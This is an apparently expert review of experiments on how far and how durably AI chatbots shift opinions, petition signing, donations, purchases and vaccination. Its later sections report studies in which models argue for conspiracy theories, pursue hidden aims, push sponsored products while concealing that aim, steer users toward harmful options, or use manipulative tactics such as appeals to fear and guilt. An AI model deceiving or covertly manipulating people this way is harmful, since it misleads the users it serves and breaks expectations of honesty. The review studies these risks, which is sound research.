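The experiment with the most follow-ups comes from a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025). Sheen had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, argue for letting people buy and sell kidneys, partly because about 80% of economists support such a market but only 44% of the public does. The chatbot used one of four styles, appealing to the general good, moral duty, emotion or a story. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own view.

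Immediately afterwards, the people who had talked to the chatbot were a little over half a point more favourable than before on a nine-point scale. No style clearly did better than the others. Of the 632 participants, 499 answered again after one week, 449 after seven weeks and 350 after eighteen weeks.

Sheen concludes that the change lasted for eighteen weeks overall, but that only the stories still had an effect after seven weeks. These conclusions come from comparing each group with its own starting point. After eighteen weeks, the people who had talked to the chatbot were still a statistically significant 0.32 points above where they had started, while the control group had barely moved. But the chatbot's effect is the difference between the two groups' changes, and Sheen found no significant difference after seven weeks (*p* = 0.20) or eighteen (*p* = 0.15). The styles also did not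 differ significantly from one another at seven weeks.

The gap after eighteen weeks was about 0.36 points, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 0.85, which is more than the original effect. The data are therefore compatible with the effect having faded completely or not at all, and only a much larger experiment could have distinguished between the two.

### Debaters, canvassers and ten months

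Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had the larger sample that such a long delay requires. They mainly wanted to find out whether AI models persuade better than skilled people. Three of their experiments concerned opinions, and a fourth concerned donations to charity. In the opinion experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

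The human persuaders varied widely in ability. Randomly recruited online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points. The researchers also ran a tournament among 1,154 such workers, and the best of them moved opinions by 7.2 points. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved opinions by 6.9 points.

The strongest competitors were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They achieved 8.3 points, but the AI beat them by 4.6 points, the canvassers by 5.9, and the random workers by 8.2. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

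For the next experiment, 43 of the debaters came back and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they moved opinions by 9.7 points, an improvement of about one point that was not statistically significant. The AI still moved opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

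In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Just over two thirds of those in the opinion experiments responded, 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10 months). Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans'.

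The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, meaning they did not publish a plan for it before collecting the data. Without such a plan, researchers can more easily choose the analysis that gives the most interesting result, even unintentionally. The risk is smaller here because they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the main experiments and only replaced the original answers with the later ones. People who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return for the follow-up as those who had talked to a human, and the AI's advantage remained after the researchers corrected for dropout.

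After ten months, 14% of the AI's effect on opinions remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect. The true human figure could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter, so the difference doesn't establish that opinions changed by an AI are almost three times as durable. The AI's larger remaining effect could simply reflect its larger effect at the start.

These results still challenge the elaboration likelihood model's prediction that carefully considered opinions last longer. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that long messages arriving within a second may leave little time for careful thought. If so, under the model the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans' did, but there is no sign of that. Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that people who were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear would be unlikely to keep doing so months later.

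### Why retention differs

The table lists the main follow-ups in order of delay. It omits the experiment on moral judgements because of its size and the one on confidence because it measured something else.

| Study | AI system | Topic | Immediate effect | Delay | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 3 weeks | 60% |
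| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | British politics | About 10 points | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Chatbot for Harris or Trump | US presidential candidates | Nearly 4 points | Over a month | 34% (25% if dropouts had reverted) |
| *Deep canvassing using AI* | AI canvasser | Immigration | *d* = 0.13–0.15 | 5 weeks | 30–40% |
| Costello and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Conspiracy theories | 16.8 points | 2 months | About 100% (76% if dropouts had reverted) |
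| Sheen | GPT-3.5 | Kidney markets | Over half a point out of 9 | 18 weeks | Unclear |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Several, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | British policy | 12.9 points | Median of 10 months | 14% |

Much of the variation among the political studies comes from how long after the conversation they measured opinions. Retention is 60% after three weeks, 30–42% after about a month and 14% after ten months. These figures suggest a steep drop followed by a long tail, like the one Hill and colleagues found for presidential advertising. If 40% of an effect remained after a month and it kept decaying at the same rate, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, rather than 14%. This inference is rough because it combines experiments that used different models and issues.

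The effects of conversations with an AI last much longer than those of television ads, which had shrunk by 90–95% after six weeks. They do not clearly last longer than the effects of ordinary writing. The newspaper opinion pieces that Coppock and colleagues tested kept about half of their effect after a month, a slightly larger share than conversations with GPT-4o kept.

The result for conspiracy theories doesn't fit this pattern. Dropout can't explain it, because three quarters of the effect would remain even under the most pessimistic assumption about the people who left. The size of the immediate effect doesn't explain it well either, because GPT-4o's effect of about 10 points on political opinions mostly disappeared within a month. The research team's habits are also an unlikely explanation, because Costello, Pennycook and Rand also worked on the voter experiment, where about two thirds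 of the effect faded.

A more plausible explanation is that they were correcting a false belief. Someone who learns that a photograph is fake has no particular reason to believe in it again next month. A voter who hears a good argument for a tax, by contrast, will soon hear good arguments against it, and may weigh the same facts differently on another day. The chatbot in the conspiracy experiment also answered the specific evidence each person found convincing, so it may have removed the reasons for the belief instead of adding reasons against it.

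None of these experiments tested this explanation by comparing corrections with changes of opinion while keeping everything else the same. If the explanation is right, we can learn little about manipulation from the most durable effect in the table, which came from giving people evidence against something false. A false belief planted by a manipulator may not last as long, because the victim can later come across the truth.

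### The number of claims

The AI's effect after ten months was probably larger mainly because it started out larger, so it matters what made the conversations so persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think it was the number of factual claims that someone could check, whether or not the claims were true.

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In one version of the experiment, the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, which cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Participants also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well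 the AI understood them fell only about half as much.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness and was a better predictor than the number of words. But the restriction changed the AI's length, speed and number of claims at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. The number of claims also doesn't easily explain why the restricted AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, even though it made more than twice as many claims. Coaching had increased the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, to only four or five. Human persuasiveness apparently depends partly on something other than the number of claims.

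Experiments that randomly varied the AI's instructions give better evidence that facts matter. In Canada, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The share of people who said they would vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 percentage points after an ordinary conversation with a chatbot that supported him, and by 2.5 points when the chatbot was told to avoid facts. They found no such difference for his opponent, Mark Carney. In the British experiments on 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to provide information worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they only told it to be as persuasive as it could.

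Telling the model to imitate deep canvassing worked worse than that basic instruction. This is surprising, because Kalla and Broockman found that arguments had no detectable effect on attitudes to immigration unless the canvassers also exchanged stories. Perhaps people expect information from a computer but warmth from a visitor. Facts may also have a larger immediate effect and stories a more lasting one, but measurements taken straight after the conversation can't show whether this is true.

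It is also unclear why making more claims would persuade people better. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without examining them. If so, persuading people with many claims would come close to manipulation even if every claim were true.

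### Model size, training and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that how developers train a model after its basic training on large amounts of text can affect how persuasive it is more than the model's size or what it knows about each user. Many people fear that AI will become more persuasive as those two factors increase.

Models trained with ten times as much computing power were 1.6 points more persuasive on average. This pattern was clear among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but not among those that companies had trained by their own methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version and 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which was probably a much larger model. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, notes that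 the gap between the two GPT-4o versions is larger than the gain the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Training them to imitate 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no significant difference. A second method used a separate model, trained on 56,283 conversations, to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for freely downloadable models, but only 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively. It raised the effect of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so someone who wants a persuasive chatbot doesn't need the largest model.

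Personalisation added even less, 0.4 points on average and never more than one. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions trained the models on details such as age and party. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, which conflicts with the 41% advantage that GPT-4o's conversations had over its written message.

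These comparisons cover only immediate effects. Hackenburg and colleagues' one-month retention figures are for GPT-4o, so they don't show whether the extra persuasion from a larger model, better training or a more informative style lasts as long as the rest of the effect.

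## Can an AI get people to act, and do they keep doing it?

A short conversation with an AI can get noticeably more people to sign a petition, give away part of a bonus or pick a particular product. There is very little evidence that they keep doing these things. When researchers gave people a second chance to donate months later, they could no longer detect an effect. Researchers have hardly begun to test whether a chatbot can start a habit.

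### Signing petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of farmed pigs. Participants then chatted for about seven minutes with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers told the model to get the person to sign without revealing this aim. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

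Afterwards everyone could sign the petition online. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and clicked a button. In the first experiment, the signing rate was 12.8 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the persuasive AI than in the control group. In the second, which used mostly different instructions and included two newer models, the difference was 19.7 points.

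The AI had smaller effects on acts that required more money or effort. Participants in the first experiment could donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the AI increased the share they gave by 4.9 percentage points, or about 8p. They could also earn money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The AI group clicked 2.3 more times on average, but this difference was no longer significant when the researchers excluded a petition about child poverty.

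Hackenburg and colleagues compared their results with earlier experiments on petitions, including some that used face-to-face canvassing or direct messages. The AI's effects were similar to those in the earlier experiments, and often larger. However, participants were paid to have the conversation, whereas a campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot.

### Changing minds and prompting action

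The conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, the effects on support for the petition and on signing it had a correlation of 0.05, which is practically zero. Across the eight sets of instructions in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

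These figures are not conclusive. With only eight data points, a correlation of 0.18 has a confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so there could still be a fairly strong link. The correlations also compare sets of instructions rather than individuals, so people who came to support a cause may still have been more likely to sign than those who didn't.

Better evidence comes from what happened when the researchers changed the instructions. In the second experiment they compared eight strategies, which they took from research on persuasion:

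- Emotional activation: vivid descriptions of suffering or injustice, meant to arouse empathy and outrage.
- Implementation intentions: a concrete plan for when, where and how the person will act.
- Identity labelling: encouraging the person to see themselves as someone who acts on their values.
- Commitment escalation: a series of verbal commitments, from a shared value to a stated intention to a pledge.
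- Anticipated regret: getting the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing.
- Information about the issue: facts, evidence and expert findings.
- Information about impact: evidence that one person's action makes a measurable difference.
- "Mega": a combination in which the model could choose from all the others.

Information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the weakest for getting people to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points. Signing rose by 23.7 points with the combination, 21.2 with making a plan and 20.6 with escalating commitments. The pattern was similar in the first experiment, where information about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200, but the two did about equally well at getting signatures.

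Hackenburg and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between persuading people and mobilising them. Opinions changed mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among existing supporters. Someone who already thinks that farms treat pigs badly may never have got around to doing anything about it, in which case a plan or a small commitment is more useful than another fact. This fits the research on exercise, where nearly half of the people who intended to exercise did not.

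The evidence for this explanation is good but not decisive. The researchers did not plan the comparison between supporters and others, although they did check that the difference wasn't just because supporters' ratings had little room to rise. Even the weakest strategy had most of the effect of the strongest one. All eight conversations got people to think about the petition for several minutes, whereas the control group talked about something unrelated. Much of the effect may come from the attention and the request rather than from any particular technique. A control group that had a neutral conversation about the petition would have shown how much.

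If the explanation is right, most of the additional signers acted in line with what they already believed. That should reassure anyone who fears that a chatbot can make people act against their convictions. But political campaigns often succeed by getting sympathisers to act, and an AI could do that for one side without changing anyone's mind. The explanation also implies that researchers who rank models or techniques by how far they shift opinions may be wrong about which ones are best at getting people to act.

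### Giving money

The AI's advantage over human persuaders carried over from opinions to donations. In their last experiment comparing AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,888 participants exchange messages with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI that talked about something non-political. Participants then received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

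The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus, or about 7p per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 points. The share of people who gave anything was 6 points higher with the AI than with a canvasser, but more of the difference in donations came from donors giving larger amounts. Participants also rated the AI higher on all seven persuasion strategies they were asked about. The largest gap was for helping them make a plan, which Claude had not been told to do. The ratings may therefore reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, and they can't show which strategy worked.

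About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 points more than those who had talked to a canvasser, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0. The original gap was 14.7 points, so at least two thirds of the AI's advantage had probably disappeared. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up or the one on opinions.

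This result doesn't show that effects on behaviour fade faster than effects on opinions. In the opinion experiments, 14% of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. If the effect on donations had shrunk by the same proportion, about 3 points would have remained. The experiment could hardly have detected an effect that small, because its control group had only 341 people and even the immediate effect had a margin of error of nearly 5 points.

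The second donation was also a new decision, made without a new conversation. It tested whether people had become more generous towards Save the Children. They could not take back the first donation, whatever they later thought of it. Some may also have felt in the second round that they had already done their share, which would hide a lasting increase in goodwill.

Talking to an AI about donating does not always lead people to donate more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with an AI adviser, discussing it with another person, or getting no advice. Donations were the same in all three groups, even though participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the AI gave more facts and justified its recommendations more often.

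The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the AI's aim. Claude was trying to raise money for one charity, whereas an adviser that helps people decide may lead some to give more and others to give less, leaving the average unchanged. Cheung's experiment also shows that people can find an AI convincing and still do what they would have done anyway, so their impressions are a poor measure of its influence.

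### Choosing a sponsored book

Donors and petition signers knew what they were agreeing to, even if the AI had not told them its aim, but shoppers may not notice that anyone is influencing them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, believing they would receive it.

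The researchers randomly marked one in five books as sponsored, so a participant who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top. Others asked one of four versions of a chatbot for recommendations. One version showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and the other three tried to persuade people to choose them. Of those three, one had no further instructions, one came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and one had instructions to hide its aim.

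| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chatbot, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

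Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot was trying to sell something. The five AI models that Salvi and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ significantly from one another.

To calculate the detection score, each participant is given the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, and these shares are averaged. Participants who noticed no promotion are given a zero. Most people scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot without labels thought it was biased, as did 14.6% of those who talked to the one that hid its aim. But hiding the aim also reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by about 20 percentage points.

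The warning and labels reduced that share by 5.7 points, which is not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1, so labels may help somewhat, but they don't stop the persuasion from working. The comparison is not fully randomised, because the researchers recruited the people who saw labels two weeks after those who didn't.

The chatbots rarely invented facts. They praised sponsored books lavishly, and either added caveats to the other books or described them briefly and flatly. Playing down the other books predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored ones did. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. They also praised sponsored books so consistently that the analysis could hardly have detected an effect of praise.

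After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, since people would otherwise have given up the books they had been talked into. But about two thirds of people in every group preferred a dollar to a book, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. The similar rates could equally mean that few people in any group cared much about their choice.

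The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. This looks like mild reactance. The chatbot had picked sponsored books at random from those that matched each participant's request, so they were probably about as good as the others, and participants had little reason to be angry. People who discover that a chatbot has sold them something bad might react more strongly.

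The experiment took place in a single session of about 11 minutes, so it can't show whether people would go back to a chatbot after learning that it had steered them, or buy from the same seller again.

### Getting vaccinated

Trials of vaccination chatbots measure actions with more serious consequences, and some measure them over months. These chatbots give people accurate information for the users' own benefit, so the trials are evidence about AI persuasion in general, not about manipulation.

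*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,671 parents of girls at ten Chinese middle schools. The vaccine protects against HPV, the virus that causes almost all cervical cancer, and the parents had to pay for it themselves. The researchers randomly chose half of the school classes and gave parents in them access to a chatbot based on GPT-4 for two weeks. By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked a vaccination for their daughter or had her vaccinated, compared with 1.8% in the control group. Nearly half of the chatbot group had asked a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the control group.

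Unlike in the petition experiments, people acted without a clear change of opinion. Parents learned more about the vaccine, but the chatbot had no significant effect on how many trusted it or were willing to vaccinate their daughters. More than 70% had been willing from the start. The chatbot may have helped some of them to book, but Hou and colleagues do not report whether the parents who booked were already willing.

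Most of the effect consisted of bookings. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the control group received the vaccine during the two weeks. The vaccine parents preferred cost $183 and often had a wait of six months or more. The researchers did not check later how many parents kept their appointments.

Parents in the chatbot group also got a reminder with a link every four days, which may have had its own effect. A trial in Argentina, *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina*, helps separate the effect of a chatbot from that of reminders. The chatbot increased COVID-19 vaccinations by 1.56 percentage points compared with no message, and it also did better than a one-way reminder. Fewer than 1% of people in the control group got vaccinated, so this small increase more than tripled the vaccination rate.

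*Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* reports a far larger effect in a trial among South Asians in Hong Kong. About 68% of the chatbot group got a flu vaccine within three months of the end of the programme, compared with 2% of the control group. The same paper cites a Hong Kong trial with people aged 65 or older in which the figures were 50.5% and 35.5%. These differences suggest that the effect depends heavily on the people, the vaccine and how easy it is to get, so none of these figures is a good estimate of a chatbot's effect elsewhere.

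The three-month period is also little help in judging how long the influence lasted, because someone who got vaccinated the day after using the chatbot counts the same as someone who went ten weeks later. This hardly matters for a vaccine, since one visit is enough to provide protection even if the influence then fades, but it matters a great deal for exercise or diet, where the benefit depends on repetition.

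### Repeated choices

In two experiments, people made the same kind of decision several times. In the first, *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), 1,283 people played a game in groups of about five. In each of five rounds, every player received ten tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pool. If the group contributed an average of at least six tokens each, everyone kept their remaining tokens as real money. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost their earnings for that round.

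In some groups, each player chatted with an AI for at least 30 seconds in every round before making a final decision. One version of the AI encouraged players to contribute more, and another encouraged them to contribute less. Groups without an AI reached the target in an average of 3.75 of the five rounds, compared with 4.2 to 4.3 for groups with the AI that encouraged higher contributions and 2.0 to 2.5 for groups with the AI that encouraged lower ones.

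The cooperative AI's effect on contributions faded after about the first round, even though it kept talking to the players. The selfish AI's effect lasted throughout the game. Players who talked to it earned 21–28% less than players without an AI, so they kept following advice that cost their group money.

Møller and colleagues warn that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the selfish AI pushed harder than the cooperative one. It typically suggested contributing two or three tokens less, while the cooperative AI suggested only one token more. The cooperative AI also had less room to raise contributions, since players without an AI already contributed 6.3 tokens on average, slightly more than they needed to. And players responded to earlier rounds, so one bad round could have affected the next without any influence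 from the AI. Because the AI spoke before every decision, the experiment can't show what players would have done once it stopped.

The other experiment, *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), covered a longer period. 576 Americans chose between pairs of equally priced products, such as two shampoos, one with less packaging. They made two rounds of four choices, and between the rounds most of them talked with an AI about sustainability for at least five minutes. Some typed to a chatbot, while others spoke to an animated character with a synthetic voice: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson or an unnamed woman.

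All four characters increased the number of low-packaging choices people made, by 0.4 to 0.6 out of four, compared with a control group that had no conversation. The text chatbot had no effect. None of the conversations made people more willing to donate to a climate cause or share information about climate change.

About two months later, half the participants returned. Those who had talked to the beluga still made 0.66 more low-packaging choices than the control group (confidence interval 0.22 to 1.10). The other characters' effects were no longer statistically significant, but they did not differ significantly from the beluga's either, so the beluga's apparent advantage may be due to chance.

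The researchers had invited participants to another session with the same AI in between, so this is not a true follow-up, and the result could reflect that second conversation as much as the first. Participants also didn't buy or receive any of the products, and the control group made more low-packaging choices each time it repeated the task. A few people said the conversations had affected their shopping, including one in the beluga group who wrote, "I didn't think it would stick with me but it did." The researchers had no purchase records to check this against.

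Neither experiment came close to testing whether a habit formed. In the research on health habits, actions took a median of about two months of repetition to become automatic. The cooperation game was over in one sitting, and the shoppers made their choices on a screen only a handful of times. To find out whether an AI can start a habit, researchers would need to record what people do in their own lives, week after week, once the AI has stopped prompting them. The petition experiments almost offered a chance to do this, because everyone who signed agreed to receive emails from a campaign. But the researchers did not store the signers' names, so their data can't show whether anyone who signed went on to do anything more.

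## Do deceit and manipulative tactics work better than honest argument?

In a single conversation, an AI can mislead people about as effectively as it can inform them. Telling it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, seems to add little. Researchers know very little about whether the false beliefs it creates last as long as true ones, partly because they usually correct the false ones before participants leave.

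### Arguing for falsehoods

The three researchers who ran the 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories later worked with a larger team to test whether AI models can also promote such theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100, and was then randomly assigned to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

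The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed almost all safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it, and the difference in size was not significant. Safeguards made no noticeable difference, as the ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9 in the second experiment.

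Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In the fourth, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory cut the share who would publicly post in support of it by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Apparently, people who had come to find a theory more plausible still hesitated to support it publicly.

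A quiz experiment measured deception by the harm it did to the victim. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others exchanged messages with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Participants knew that the advice "may or may not be helpful."

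People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Claude raised this by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. The human persuaders raised or lowered it by 7.8 points. Deception seems to have had the larger effect, but it also had more answers to change, since most would have been right anyway. Claude's honest advice corrected about 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, while its deceptive advice turned about 22% of the would-be right answers wrong.

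Claude's deceptive advice also became less effective during the quiz. With each question, people accepted its wrong answers about 1.6 percentage points less often, while their acceptance of its right answers did not fall significantly. People who had once stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one then followed its advice 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way. The analysis was exploratory, and people who know a lot are both more likely to catch an error and less likely to need advice. Still, it suggests that people lose trust fairly quickly in an AI that lies about things they can check.

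*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) found that deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones. In the study, 1,192 people rated news headlines before and after reading explanations by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The deceptive explanations gave reasons why a true headline was false or a false one true. They may have been more convincing partly because honest explanations often confirm what readers already think, which leaves less room to change their minds.

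### Telling an AI to manipulate

These experiments don't show whether manipulative tactics help, because an AI can argue for a falsehood in a calm, reasonable tone. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest test of the tactics themselves, in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first gave their opinion on a 0–100 scale. Depending on the experiment, they were asked about a public policy, how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two dietary supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly split them into three groups. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments. The other two exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to prefer the risky fund. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics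 with one of these groups, while for the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and made two decisions. The first was whether to commit in principle, for example by signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial adviser. The second was whether to donate part of a bonus, invest it or spend it on a trial of the supplement. Participants did not learn until the end that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

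The researchers used another language model to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies by the model that they had told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies by the model that had only a goal. The outcomes differed much less:

| Topic | Existing opinion strengthened | Opinion reversed | Commitment in principle | Use of bonus |
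|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Both models beat the cards | Both models beat the cards | Both models beat the cards | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both models beat the cards, and the manipulative one did best | Both models beat the cards | No significant difference | Both models beat the cards |
| Health | The goal-only model did worse than the cards | The manipulative model beat the other two groups | No significant difference | No significant difference |

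The manipulative model clearly did better than the goal-only model on just two of the twelve outcomes, both opinions. It had no detectable advantage in getting people to do anything. In the health experiments, the cards carried what looked like reviews from ordinary users and were unusually persuasive, which may be one reason the AI did so badly there.

Manipulative tactics may still be of some use. Even when instructed to manipulate, the model used no detectable cue in about 70% of its replies, so the experiments compared a moderate amount of manipulation with a small amount. The researchers also counted cues only in the policy conversations, where the instructions made no difference to the outcomes, and not in finance or health, where the instructions sometimes helped.

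People were less likely to change their opinion when the AI appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to when it maligned another group or cast doubt on their surroundings and sources of information. No individual cue was associated with what people did. These are only correlations, because the researchers did not randomly assign the cues. For example, the AI may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting. Still, the pattern fits poorly with the popular picture of manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the research, gives the example of an AI using fear to pressure someone into a bad decision about their health. In the study, appeals to fear were associated with less opinion change, although only in the policy conversations, and the AI was least effective on health.

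*The Hidden Puppet Master* also found little connection between manipulative language and influence. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, and in some conversations it had a hidden aim. The researchers applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. These produced nine scores, including whether the text contained a manipulative strategy, but only an overall rating of persuasiveness was significantly correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). However, the researchers measured the size of the change regardless of direction, so they counted people who moved away from the AI's position as well as those who moved towards it.

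### Hidden aims

A smaller experiment seems at first to contradict the DeepMind results. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine choosing a product, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with a personal problem, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Of the three harmful products, for example, one was probably a scam, one was over budget, and one was cheap at first but required a subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o, and rated them again.

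One version of the model tried to help people, a second had a hidden instruction to steer them towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics. In the financial scenarios, people shifted to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the helpful version, 61.4% with the second and 59.6% with the third. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the helpful version.) For personal problems, the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5% respectively.

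These effects look far larger than those in the DeepMind experiments, but the studies made different comparisons. Sabour and colleagues compared an adviser working against the user with one working for the user, while Akbulut and colleagues used the harder comparison with one-sided cards. The choices in the smaller experiment were also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by making a bad decision.

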